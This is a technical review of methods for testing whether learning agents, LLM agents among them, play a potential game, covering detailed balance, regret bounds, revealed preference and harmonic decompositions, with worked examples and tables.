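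The observer must also leave out the period before long-run frequencies settle. If many short runs of the prisoner's dilemma start from mutual cooperation, most moves are towards defection, and an observer who counts moves in each direction could mistake this for irreversibility. *Large sample tests for stationarity and reversibility in finite Markov chains* (Edwards, 1979) gives tests of both properties for many repeated sequences. Estimating transition probabilities and multiplying them around loops also avoids the problem, because these probabilities stay the same throughout a run.

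Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, multiplied transition probabilities in this way for language models that repeatedly revise a single state. In one task, GPT-5 Nano received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and had to produce another. About 20,000 attempts produced 645 words and 140 triangles, each made of three words with observed transitions in both directions between every pair. The products in the two directions around these triangles agreed within sampling error. They also agreed for 620 triangles from an agent that proposes formulas to fit data.

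Song and colleagues then fitted a potential and measured how well differences in it correlated with the logarithms of the transition ratios. They repeated the analysis on data with randomly reassigned transitions and on data simulated from a reversible process. As negative controls, they used agents whose states were meaningless strings of random numbers.

| Agent | Pairs of states | Correlation | With random transitions | With a reversible process |
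|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word generation, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random numbers, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random numbers, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

A high correlation does not establish reversibility, since GPT-5 Nano's 0.77 is well below the 0.90 that a reversible process would give with the same amount of data. The tests also cover only pairs of states with transitions in both directions. In the formula-fitting data, another 18,935 pairs had transitions in only one direction, where strong irreversibility would appear. Song and colleagues found these pairs mostly consistent with the fitted potential, but most of them had only one observed transition. A model revising its own output is not playing a game, so the fitted potential can't be used to infer payoffs between agents.

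### How much data many agents need

With many agents, the observer can't wait for every combination of actions to recur, and has to assume that each agent responds to only a few others. Most results on how much data this takes concern the Ising model, a model of magnets from physics. In game terms, each agent has two actions and chooses between them by logit response, and its gains are sums of one term for each agent it responds to.

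*Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) gives an algorithm that recovers the graph from one-at-a-time play. If each agent has at most d neighbours, the number of choices needed per agent grows logarithmically with the number of agents, polynomially with d, and exponentially with the strength of the agents' interactions. Earlier work shows that some exponential dependence on interaction strength is unavoidable. Strong interactions make mistakes rare, as a large β does in matching pennies.

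Their algorithm needs only a log of changes, without the revisions in which an agent kept its action. Counting these changes alone can give the wrong log-odds. In the coordination game, when agent 2 plays A, agent 1 switches from A to B as often as from B to A in the long run, because play is reversible. The counts therefore give log-odds of zero, which would mean that agent 1 is indifferent. Dividing each count by the time spent in the starting combination corrects this when there are only a few combinations. Agent 1 spends 2.7 times as long at A as at B, so its rate of switching from B to A is 2.7 times the rate from A to B, which gives the correct log-odds of −1.

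However, Gaitonde and colleagues assume that interactions are symmetric, so every game they consider has an exact potential. To test for one, the observer needs a method that allows the two sensitivities on a link to differ. *Maximum likelihood reconstruction for Ising models with asynchronous updates* (2012) derives such methods for both logs that record every revision and logs that record only changes. The order of events is essential for estimating the two sensitivities separately. *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* (2020) compares two methods on simulated records. When interactions are fully asymmetric, the method that uses the order of events recovers them much better than the one that assumes equilibrium.

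Agents may also respond to several neighbours jointly, as in the tool game. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (2024), also by Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, shows that an algorithm can learn such interactions efficiently from trajectories, even where a known computational barrier hinders learning from independent snapshots.

Results that carry the label "learning games" often promise less than an observer needs.

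- For the pairwise games that Ghoshal and Honorio study, with p agents, m actions each and at most d neighbours, on the order of m⁴d⁴·log(pd) observations are enough to approximate the equilibria, and every method needs at least on the order of d·log(pm).
- Honorio (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games*, finds that recovering the pure equilibria of n agents, each affected by at most k others, takes on the order of kn·log²n observations when k is small.
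- *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) shows that logistic regression comes close to a lower limit, on the order of k·log n, for games in which payoffs are linear in the others' actions.

All three concern equilibria, which are not enough to test for a potential. For instance, the prisoner's dilemma and Yildiz's variant have the same equilibrium. Ghoshal and Honorio also note that different graphs can produce the same equilibria, so an observer who recovers the equilibria correctly may still have the wrong graph.

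### Multiple tests, missing cells and memory

Two agents with ten actions each have 2,025 four-cycles. If an observer tests each at the 5% level, about 100 will appear to violate an exact potential even when one exists. Dividing the 5% among all the tests raises the threshold for detecting a violation from 2.0 to 4.2 standard errors. Only 81 of the 2,025 four-cycle equations are independent. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) replaces four-cycles with a condition based on averages over actions, which reduces the number of equalities from order m⁴ to order m² when each agent has m actions.

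A single joint test avoids the multiple-testing problem. The observer fits the choices once with unrestricted gains and once with an exact potential, then compares twice the difference in log-likelihood to a chi-squared distribution with 81 degrees of freedom. This test does not identify which loop fails, and if the violation is confined to one loop, it is less sensitive than a test of that loop chosen in advance.

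A missing cell removes every loop that passes through it. With three agents and two actions each, an observer could measure seven of the twelve comparisons perfectly and still be unable to test for a potential if those seven connect all eight combinations without forming a loop, because any seven gains would then fit some potential. The amount of data needed therefore depends on rare events. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019) finds that the sequence length needed to check whether a process matches a known one depends on the long-run share of the known process's rarest state and on how quickly the effect of its starting state fades. In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 5, the rarest state is mutual cooperation, with a share of about one in 22,000.

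Zero counts also cause trouble in cells that the agents do visit. *On compatibility/incompatibility of two discrete probability distributions* (2019) notes that the cross-product criterion can't establish compatibility when two probability tables have zeros in the same positions, and offers a condition on the rank of a matrix instead. But that condition assumes the probabilities are exactly zero, whereas a logit responder gives every action a positive probability. Adding half a choice to each count keeps the log-odds finite, but in a cell with 100 choices and no mistakes, the resulting log-odds of 5.3 mostly reflect the number of choices.

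Memory can distort the estimates without any obvious sign in the counts. Suppose both agents in matching pennies repeat their previous action half the time out of habit and otherwise use logit response with β = 1. If one randomly chosen agent updates at a time, each agent picks the better action 69% of the time, compared with 88% without the habit, and the log-odds shrink from 2.0 to 0.8. The same habit in the coordination game leaves the long-run log-odds unchanged, so in these two games it makes a real violation look smaller but does not create a false one.

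To detect this habit, the observer can split each cell by the agent's previous action. In matching pennies, an agent already playing the better action chooses it again 94% of the time, while an agent playing the other action switches to the better one only 44% of the time. For an agent without memory, both figures would be 88%.

Language-model agents may depend on much more of the past than their last action. In one example from Li and colleagues, GPT-2 gave different answers to the same questions when it received the same five prewritten messages in reverse order. GPT-2 is far less capable than current models, but any agent that keeps a conversation in its prompt can respond to the order of earlier messages. For two agents with two actions each, splitting cells by both agents' previous actions turns four cells into sixteen, and each further round of history multiplies the number by four.

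## What can be inferred when the learning rule is different or unknown?

An observer can convert log-odds into payoff gains only if the agents use memoryless logit response. An observer who doubts that they do can instead assume an equilibrium without modeling how the agents reached it, assume only that the agents have little regret, or specify a learning rule with memory and fit payoffs to the record. Methods that assume less about learning require more knowledge of something else, such as the prices the agents faced, the rules of the game or the size of a bonus.

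### Equilibrium play when prices change

Revealed preference theory tests whether choices fit some fixed payoff function, whatever its shape. Suppose an agent divides a budget among several goods, and the observer sees the prices and the agent's bundle each day. If the agent buys bundle A on Monday when bundle B costs less, it must prefer A to B. If it buys B on Tuesday when A costs less, no fixed payoff function that rewards having more can explain both choices.

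Sydney Afriat, an economist, turned this idea into a complete test in 1967. Let pₜ be the prices on day t and xₜ the agent's bundle. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, restates the theorem, the choices fit a fixed payoff function if and only if there are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of days s and t,

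uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the agent's payoff on day t, λₜ is roughly the value of an extra dollar that day, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the bundle from day s would have cost on day t than the one the agent chose. If that amount is negative, the agent passed up a cheaper bundle, so uₛ must be below uₜ. A linear program can check whether suitable values of uₜ and λₜ exist. If they do, a concave payoff function also fits the data, so no finite record of one agent's choices can show that its payoffs aren't concave.

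The test loses most of its power to rule anything out in a game, because an agent's payoff function may change whenever the others' choices change. Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, explains that each agent has to be consistent only across days on which all the other agents made exactly the same choices. With continuous quantities there may be no two such days, and then every record fits some game. Deb also reports that potential games can explain any two observations that games in general can explain, so requiring a potential hardly makes the test stricter.

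Requiring a concave potential does restrict the data. Deb proves that a record fits equilibrium play in a game with a concave ordinal potential if and only if there are numbers Vₜ and λₜⁱ > 0 such that, for every pair of days s and t,

Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + Σᵢ λₜⁱ · pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ),

where the sum runs over the agents. Vₜ is the value of the potential on day t. The inequalities have the same form as Afriat's, except that all the agents share V and each has its own weight λ on each day.

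We can illustrate the test with bundles from one of Deb's examples. Two goods cost 1 and 2 on the first day, and 2 and 1 on the second.

| | First day's bundle | Second day's bundle | Extra cost of buying the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | −4 on both days |
| Agent 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1 on both days |

Agent 1 buys more of whichever good is more expensive. On each day, the bundle it bought on the other day would have cost 4 less, so it fails Afriat's test. Two agents that both behaved like agent 1 would also fail the joint test, because V₁ and V₂ would each have to be less than the other. But agents 1 and 2 together pass. If we set V₁ = V₂ = 0 and give agent 1 a weight of 1 and agent 2 a weight of 5, the right-hand side is −4 + 5 = 1 on both days.

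In a group of any size, if one agent satisfies all of its own inequalities by some margin, we can make the whole group pass by giving the other agents tiny weights, however erratically they behave. A pass may therefore be evidence about only one agent.

*Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015) applied the joint test to electricity use in the ten zones of the Ontario grid over 79 days from January 2014. The two prices were the average electricity prices before and after noon, and a zone's action was its consumption in each half of the day. No zone on its own passed Afriat's test. Measurement noise could plausibly explain six of the failures, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain those of the Essa, West, Toronto and East zones. The ten zones together passed the joint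 test. In the potential the researchers built from the solution, power before noon is worth more than power after noon.

The paper correctly concludes that the zones' behaviour is consistent with a concave potential game, but this is weak evidence that the zones were playing one. The test has 869 free numbers here, 79 values of V and 790 weights. Each zone failed when tested alone, so no single zone explains the joint pass, but zones that are inconsistent on different pairs of days can pass when tested together. The test also treats prices as an outside influence, although prices in Ontario depend partly on demand. The same paper simulates three agents that choose at random, observed 20 times with some noise. These agents passed about 30% of the time, even after an algorithm had tuned the prices to help the test detect them.

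Failing the test doesn't rule out a potential either. Deb sketches how to build a non-concave potential for two-agent data that violate the inequalities. An equilibrium condition fixes how the potential changes with each agent's own action near an observed point, but only concavity links its values at different points. Concavity is a substantial assumption, because the equilibria of a smooth game with a concave potential are the points where the potential is highest, and a concave function can't have two separate peaks. The test therefore excludes games in which agents can coordinate on either of two distinct outcomes, even if those games have a potential.

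### The set of games that fit observed equilibria

When each agent has a finite number of actions, the observer can search directly for all payoffs that fit. Ziani and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, consider two agents that play slightly different versions of one game in several markets. In each market, the observer sees the share of time e(a, s) that agent 1 plays a while agent 2 plays s. The method assumes that these shares form a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it came up. For agent 1, this requires

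Σₛ e(a, s) · [u₁(a, s) − u₁(a′, s)] ≥ 0

for every pair of actions a and a′, and agent 2 must satisfy the same kind of condition.

The shares are data and the payoffs are unknown, so these inequalities are linear in the unknowns. The payoffs that satisfy them form a convex set, which a computer can search efficiently even for large games. To test for an exact potential, the observer adds an unknown value Φ for each combination of actions and requires every gain to equal the change in Φ. The computer then finds how much the game would have to vary between markets to fit the observations. If this is more than the observer thinks possible, the game has no exact potential.

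But Ziani and colleagues point out that a game in which every payoff is the same constant fits any observations, because no agent can gain by switching. A constant game also has an exact potential. So if the observer knows nothing about the payoffs beyond the equilibrium shares, this test can never rule out a potential game.

Known changes to the payoffs, such as a tax or a bonus, solve this problem. Suppose two agents always play the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, in which each chooses A half the time. If agent 1 then gets a known bonus of 1 for playing A, it remains willing to randomise only if agent 2's share of A falls to 25%. The observer can infer that, without the bonus, agent 1's gain from choosing A over B rises by 1 as agent 2's share of A rises from 25% to 50%. Because the gain is linear in that share, it rises by 4 as the share goes from 0% to 100%. If agent 2 gets the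 bonus instead, agent 1's share of A rises to 75%, and the same calculation gives −4 for agent 2. These two figures are the agents' sensitivities to each other, and the difference between them, 8, is the four-cycle sum. Because this sum is not zero, the game has no exact potential.

Like the earlier bonus for cooperating, this one works for any β, but only if both agents are exactly at the mixed equilibrium, which many learning agents never reach.

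Ziani and colleagues also consider an observer who learns each agent's average payoff in every market. This observer needs four sufficiently different equilibria to recover the full payoffs of two agents with two actions each. If the equilibria are nearly identical, small differences between the markets can cause large errors in the estimated payoffs.

### Agents with little regret

Agents that are still learning may never reach an equilibrium, but many learning algorithms guarantee that regret shrinks over time. An agent's regret over T rounds is at most ε if, for every fixed action a′,

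(1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(aₜ, sₜ) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a′, sₜ) − ε,

where aₜ is what the agent played in round t and sₜ is what the others played. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this inequality to estimate how much advertisers value a click, without assuming any particular algorithm.

They study auctions for advertising positions next to search results. An advertiser's position depends on its bid and a quality score, and it pays only when someone clicks. The observer knows the rules, the scores and everyone's bids, so it can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and at what cost. The only unknown in an advertiser's payoff is v, its value per click. If its actual bids brought x clicks a day for a total cost of c, and a fixed bid z would have brought x(z) clicks for c(z), the inequality becomes

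v · [x − x(z)] ≥ c − c(z) − ε.

Suppose an advertiser has no regret about its bid, which gets it 40 clicks a day for $40. A higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks for $50 more, so a click is worth at most $2.50 to the advertiser. A lower bid would have brought 20 fewer clicks for $30 less, so a click is worth at least $1.50. If we allow a regret of $5 a day, the range widens to $1.25–$2.75.

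The observer usually doesn't know ε, so Nekipelov and colleagues compute the set of all pairs of v and ε that fit the bids. Each alternative bid z rules out everything on one side of a straight line, which makes the set convex. When clicks and costs vary continuously enough with the bid, the estimation error from N auctions shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3). An earlier method that assumed an equilibrium had a rate of N^(−1/3). With a million auctions, the weaker assumption makes the error bound about 2.4 times larger, ignoring constants.

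In data from Microsoft's search auctions, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. In each advertiser's account, some listings had almost no regret, as if the bids were already best responses. Most had regret well above zero, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) shows sets of possible values for nine of the bidders that changed their bids most often in each of six markets, and notes that the method cannot identify a single value for each bidder.

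Later work tries to narrow the set to a single value. The simplest choice is the value with the lowest regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) instead averages all candidate values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises. If regret rises steeply on one side of the minimum and slowly on the other, the estimate moves towards the side where it rises slowly. In two sets of repeated games, this consistently gave better estimates than the lowest-regret value. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews further extensions, including one that predicted advertisers' behaviour after a change in supply better than classical methods did. Lomys and Magnolfi address AI agents specifically in a 2024 working paper, *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, which *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*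 (2024) cites.

An observer who knows the rules of an auction can compute every payoff once it has a range for each v, and can then run the four-cycle test for all the values in the range. Without known rules, the regret inequalities are much less useful. Take two agents with actions A and B, and let g_A and g_B be agent 1's gains from switching from A to B when agent 2 plays A and B. Always playing B would have changed agent 1's payoff only in the rounds when it played A. If f is the share of rounds spent in each combination, low regret therefore means

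f(A, A)·g_A + f(A, B)·g_B ≤ ε and f(B, A)·g_A + f(B, B)·g_B ≥ −ε.

When all four combinations are equally frequent, these conditions require only that g_A + g_B be within 4ε of zero. Agent 1's gains are −2 and +2 in matching pennies and −1 and +1 in the coordination game, so both games fit perfectly, and the same is true for agent 2. The constant game fits any record here too, because an agent that is always indifferent has no regret. Regret inequalities alone therefore cannot rule out a potential. They also ignore the order of events, which contains much of the evidence against a potential.

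An observer who assumes low regret cannot check that assumption without knowing the payoffs. In tests with known payoffs, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that pre-trained language models often had little regret in repeated games but failed to be no-regret learners in some simple cases.

An observer who can pay the agents can learn much more. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) considers a mediator who doesn't know the agents' payoffs, sees only what happens in each round and can add non-negative payments. If an agent with little regret switches from one action to another that carries a payment, the payment is roughly an upper bound on how much better the first action was without it. The paper's algorithms learn the payoff differences between each agent's own actions, which the four-cycle test requires.

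For n agents with M combinations of actions in total, learning these differences to within ε takes on the order of M·n³/ε² rounds. The best earlier bound grew with the fifth power of M. For ten agents with two actions each and an accuracy of 0.1, the new bound is about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method also assumes that the mediator labels each round with a "context", and that the agents treat the rounds with each label as a separate learning problem and have little regret within each one. An agent that refused actions in order to get larger payments would break this assumption.

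Yorulmaz and Başar then use the estimates to steer the agents towards the equilibrium that the mediator prefers, while the average payment per round shrinks to zero. An auditor would have to stop before this stage, because steering changes the behaviour the auditor wants to explain.

### Fitting payoffs and learning together

DIML, the method of An and Du, needs no payments or known rules, but it does need an explicit model of learning. Each agent keeps a score Qᵢ(a) for each of its actions. After a round in which the others played sₜ, it updates every score, including those of actions it didn't take:

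Qᵢ(a) ← (1 − α)·Qᵢ(a) + α·uᵢ(a, sₜ).

The larger the learning rate α, the faster the agent forgets older rounds. In the next round, the agent explores with probability ε by choosing an action at random. Otherwise it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Qᵢ(a)). With α = 1 and no exploration, this rule is the memoryless logit response to the others' last actions.

To fit the model, the computer starts with a guess at the payoffs, in the form of a neural network that takes everyone's actions as input. It uses the network to calculate the payoff each of an agent's possible actions would have given in the first round, updates the agent's scores, and calculates the probability of the action the agent took next. It does the same for every agent and every later round, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-likelihood of the record. The computer then adjusts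 the network to raise the log-likelihood, by tracing how each payoff affects the scores in all the later rounds, and repeats the process with the adjusted network.

An and Du tested the method on simulated agents.

| Source of the payoffs | Agents | Actions each | Results with the correct learning parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random neural network | 4 | 5 | Lower error than fitting a separate payoff for every combination |
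| Congestion tolls or public-goods subsidies | 3 | 7 | Close to a model that knew the form of the payoff rule, which had almost no error |
| A random network that depends on the agent's own action and how many agents chose each action | 40–300 | 10–40 | Very small errors in payoff differences at every size, but worse predictions of joint behaviour in larger groups |

The largest simulations are possible only because payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each action. Even then, the recorded play covers a tiny part of the game. An and Du measure accuracy in situations that occur in held-out runs, so their results provide little evidence about accuracy for action combinations that agents rarely play. The network still produces payoffs for those combinations, and if a four-cycle includes one of them, the cycle's sum depends on how the network extrapolates rather than on what the agents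 did.

An and Du don't test for a potential, but an observer could do so by adapting the earlier joint test. The observer would also fit a single network for Φ that supplies every agent's gains, then compare how well the two versions predict new runs.

The comparison depends on an accurate learning model. With the wrong learning parameters, An and Du's predictions for the four-agent game got worse as the fitting went on. Assuming the wrong learning rate can also hide a potential, as it can in the coordination game, where each agent's sensitivity to the other is 2. Both agents have β = 1, but agent 1 has α = 1 and agent 2 has α = 0.5. The observer measures their responses by having each of them play against a script that tosses a fair coin.

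Agent 1 copies the script's last action 73% of the time. Agent 2 does so only 62% of the time, because half the weight in its scores comes from earlier rounds, which are unrelated to the last toss. If the observer assumes α = 1 for both, the estimated sensitivities are 2 and 0.98. The four-cycle sum then appears to be about 1, and the observer wrongly concludes that there is no exact potential. The record does contain evidence against this assumption, since Agent 2's choices also depend on what the script did two rounds ago, which would be impossible if α were 1.

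### Starting from the payoffs instead

Some methods instead take the payoffs as known and infer the learning rule. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras, 2023) does this with typically only five observations from one short run. It fits polynomial equations to the observed rates of change in the agents' mixed strategies.

Five observations would normally be far too few, so the method adds constraints from game theory. For example, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, interchangeable agents must follow the same rule, and agents may have to move on the whole towards higher payoffs. Sum-of-squares optimisation lets a computer enforce these constraints at every mixed strategy, not only the observed ones. The method recovered the learning rules almost perfectly in matching pennies, in a rock-paper-scissors game with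 chaotic play and in congestion games with many equilibria.

Each observation gives the agents' exact or nearly exact probabilities and how fast those probabilities are changing, which is much more information than a line in a log contains. Sakos and colleagues also argue that an observer could learn the payoffs beforehand by questioning the agents. The method needs those payoffs, and anyone who has them can run the four-cycle test directly, so the method can't show whether a hidden potential exists.

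### One trajectory, two explanations

An observer who knows neither the payoffs nor the learning rule may be unable to tell a game with a potential from one without. Suppose two agents update simultaneously with β = 1, and each payoff is either 1 or −1. Agent 1 wants to match agent 2 and expects agent 2 to repeat its last action. The observer sees that agent 2 usually plays the opposite of agent 1's last action. This could be because agent 2 wants to differ from agent 1 and expects it to repeat its action, or because agent 2 wants to match agent 1 and expects it to switch, like a gambler who thinks that tails is due after heads.

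| Agent 1 just played | If agent 2 wants to differ, it expects | It then plays B | If agent 2 wants to match, it expects | It then plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 88% of the time | B | 88% of the time |
| B | B | 12% of the time | A | 12% of the time |

Under the first explanation, the game is matching pennies, which has no potential of any kind. Under the second, both agents have the same payoff function, which is itself an exact potential. Every possible log has the same probability under both explanations, so we cannot tell which is correct by collecting a longer log.

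The accuracy of agent 2's expectations doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. In the long run, agent 1 repeats its previous action in exactly half of the rounds, so expecting a repeat and expecting a switch are equally accurate. Regret doesn't distinguish them because the agents match half the time, which gives agent 2 an average payoff of 0 under either explanation. Always playing A or always playing B would also have given it an average of 0.

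DIML would choose matching pennies, because it scores each action by the average payoff that action would have earned in the past, so its simulated agents act as if the past will repeat itself. The constraint that agents move towards higher payoffs would lead to the same choice. In both cases, the conclusion that no potential exists would come from the assumption about learning, since the record fits the other explanation equally well.

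An intervention can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the observer replaces agent 1 with a script that always plays A, and agent 2 keeps playing B 88% of the time. If agent 2 wants to differ, its average payoff is only 0.24 below that of its best fixed action. If it wants to match, the shortfall is 1.76, and it would have to keep losing 88% of rounds without learning from them. The observer can then reject the second explanation by assuming only that agent 2 wouldn't tolerate so much regret. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator could do almost the same thing by paying agent 1 enough to play A.

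A bonus can distinguish the two explanations without any assumption about regret if it depends on both agents' actions. If agent 2 gets an extra 2 whenever the actions match, an agent that wanted to differ becomes indifferent and plays B half the time after agent 1 plays A. An agent that wanted to match and expects agent 1 to switch now plays B 98% of the time. A bonus for playing A, whatever agent 1 does, would not distinguish the explanations because it changes agent 2's choices by the same amount under both.

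## What payoffs make learning agents cycle?

When the estimated gains show that a game has no exact potential, the next step is to measure how far it is from a potential game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* does this by splitting any finite game into a part with a potential, a harmonic part in which gains circulate, and a remainder that doesn't affect anyone's choices. Most games have both a potential part and a harmonic part. Many learners settle if the harmonic part is absent, and some common ones never settle if it is the only part.

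### Splitting a game by hand

We can draw a game as a network in which each point is a combination of actions and each link joins two points that differ in one agent's action. The flow along a link is the payoff that agent gains by switching actions, and it changes sign if the agent switches back.

- The potential part has an exact potential, Φ.
- In the harmonic part, the gains from all the moves out of any combination sum to zero.
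- The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other agents do, so it produces no gains at all.

To find the split, we use least squares to choose the Φ whose changes best fit the gains. The harmonic part is what remains of each gain after subtracting the change in Φ. At the best fit, the remainders for moves out of any combination sum to zero, because if their total were positive, lowering Φ there would improve the fit, and if it were negative, raising Φ would.

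With two agents and two actions each, there is only one loop, and the harmonic part is the loop's total gain divided equally among its four moves. For example, two agents might play coordination and matching pennies at once, each adding its own payoffs from the two games. If their actions match, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 0. If they differ, agent 1 gets −1 and agent 2 gets 1.

| Move | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
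|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 goes from A to B while agent 1 plays A | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Agent 1 goes from A to B while agent 2 plays B | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Agent 2 goes back to A while agent 1 plays B | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Agent 1 goes back to A while agent 2 plays A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Sum | +8 | 0 | +8 |

The potential column lists the gains of the coordination game, and the harmonic column lists the gains of matching pennies. The potential part gives each agent a payoff of 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch, and the nonstrategic part adds 0.5 in every case.

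All four moves are improvements, so agents that best-respond one at a time cycle forever, even though half of the game is pure coordination. If we multiply the coordination payoffs by p and leave the harmonic part unchanged, agent 2's gain from avoiding a match becomes 2 − p. Once p exceeds 2, both agents want to match, and they settle.

### Learning in harmonic games

A game with no potential part is a harmonic game. It has a pure equilibrium only in special cases. At such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching actions. Since the gains from all possible switches must sum to zero, each gain must be zero, so every agent is indifferent between all its actions. A harmonic game always has a mixed equilibrium in which every agent plays all its actions equally often.

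*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) shows that exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule, doesn't converge to this equilibrium. Under this rule, each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The analysis assumes that time is continuous and that agents know the expected payoff of each action against the others' current mixed strategies. In any harmonic game, from almost any starting point, the mixed strategies return arbitrarily close to where they started infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

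The proof treats the mixed strategies as a fluid. With a suitable measure of volume, any region of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, and the total volume available is finite. The region therefore can't keep moving into new space forever and must eventually overlap its original position.

Legacci and colleagues also find that the product of all the agents' probabilities for all their actions never changes during play. Suppose that in matching pennies agent 1 starts by playing A 70% of the time and agent 2 plays it 50% of the time. The product is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0525. At equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so the agents can never reach equilibrium. Instead, each agent's probability of playing A swings between 30% and 70%.

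They also ran the dynamics on three-agent blends of a potential game and a harmonic game. Recurrence broke down as the potential game's share increased. They leave open how the dynamics behave in such blends in general.

Real agents learn in rounds, so in matching pennies each update carries them slightly outside the closed curve they would follow in continuous time. Near the equilibrium, with a learning rate of 0.01, one circuit takes about 630 rounds, and each circuit is about 3% wider than the last. An observer with a few hundred rounds of data would see a slow drift and might not recognise it as part of a cycle.

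*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the recurrence result to a wider family of no-regret rules. It also shows that in discrete time, standard versions of these rules may end up cycling through best responses forever. But if each agent adds an extrapolation step, in which it acts on a forecast of its next payoffs, the mixed strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point. So agents don't always cycle in a harmonic game, and convergence of their mixed strategies doesn't show that a game has a potential part.

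### Games close to a potential game

A small harmonic part limits how far from equilibrium agents can keep cycling. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* measures the distance between two games by the largest difference in what an agent gains from the same change of action. Suppose a game with h combinations of actions is within distance δ of a potential game. If agents improve their payoffs one at a time, they end up among combinations where no agent could gain more than hδ by changing its action.

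To see why, suppose play keeps returning to some combination. Any improvement from there is part of a loop of at most h moves. Each move in the loop raises the mover's payoff, so it can lower the nearby game's potential by at most δ. The potential must end where it began, so a single move can raise it by at most (h − 1)δ, and the mover can gain at most hδ.

In one of the paper's examples, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. The game has no exact potential, because the gains around one loop sum to 4, but it is within δ = 1 of a game that has one. With nine combinations of choices, the agents must end up at one where nobody can gain more than 9 by switching, and the only such combination is both working.

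The bound is much weaker with many agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions, so even a δ of 0.01 allows gains of up to about 10. The paper's bound for logit responders also depends on the number of combinations. With β = 1 and the same δ, it allows the share of time spent in a combination to differ by almost 1 from the share given by the potential formula, which rules out practically nothing.

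In games further from a potential game, tiny changes in payoffs can decide whether play settles. In another of the paper's examples, the gains around the only loop are 1, 2, −θ and 1, where θ is a very small positive number. Agents that improve one at a time stop before the third move because it would lower the mover's payoff by θ. If the third gain is +θ instead, they cycle forever. With θ = 0.01, the loop sums to 3.99 in the first case and 4.01 in the second, so the harmonic parts are almost identical.

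### Potentialness and convergence

Bichler and four co-authors turned the split into a single number in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*. The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all links. Potentialness is then

P = (size of the potential part) / (size of the potential part + size of the harmonic part).

Potentialness, P, is 1 for a game with an exact potential and 0 for a harmonic game. In the worked example, the potential part has size √(4 × 1²) = 2 and the harmonic part has size √(4 × 2²) = 4, so P = 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. The two games that differ only in the sign of θ have potentialness 0.416 and 0.412.

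The paper reports a potentialness of 0 for matching pennies, 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.94 for the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. In the version in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, the agents get 3 and 2 at one event, 2 and 3 at the other, and nothing if they go to different ones. The gains around the loop are −2, +2, −3 and +3, which sum to zero, so this version has an exact potential and a potentialness of 1, not 0.94. Bichler and colleagues cite a textbook for their payoffs without printing them. A potentialness of 0.94 would require a less symmetric version, for example one in which agent 1 gets 2.7 instead of 2 at its less preferred event.

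For their main experiment, they generated a million random games for each combination of agent and action numbers, drawing every payoff independently between 0 and 1. As games grew, average potentialness fell and the values clustered more tightly around the average. We can explain this by counting the independent numbers needed to describe each part of a game, because with independent random payoffs, the part's expected squared size is proportional to that count. The last column of the table uses these counts to estimate a typical potentialness, though the estimate is only rough for the smallest games because their values vary widely.

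| Agents | Actions each | Numbers in the potential part | Numbers in the harmonic part | Typical potentialness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 10 | 999 | 1,701 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,023 | 4,097 | 0.33 |

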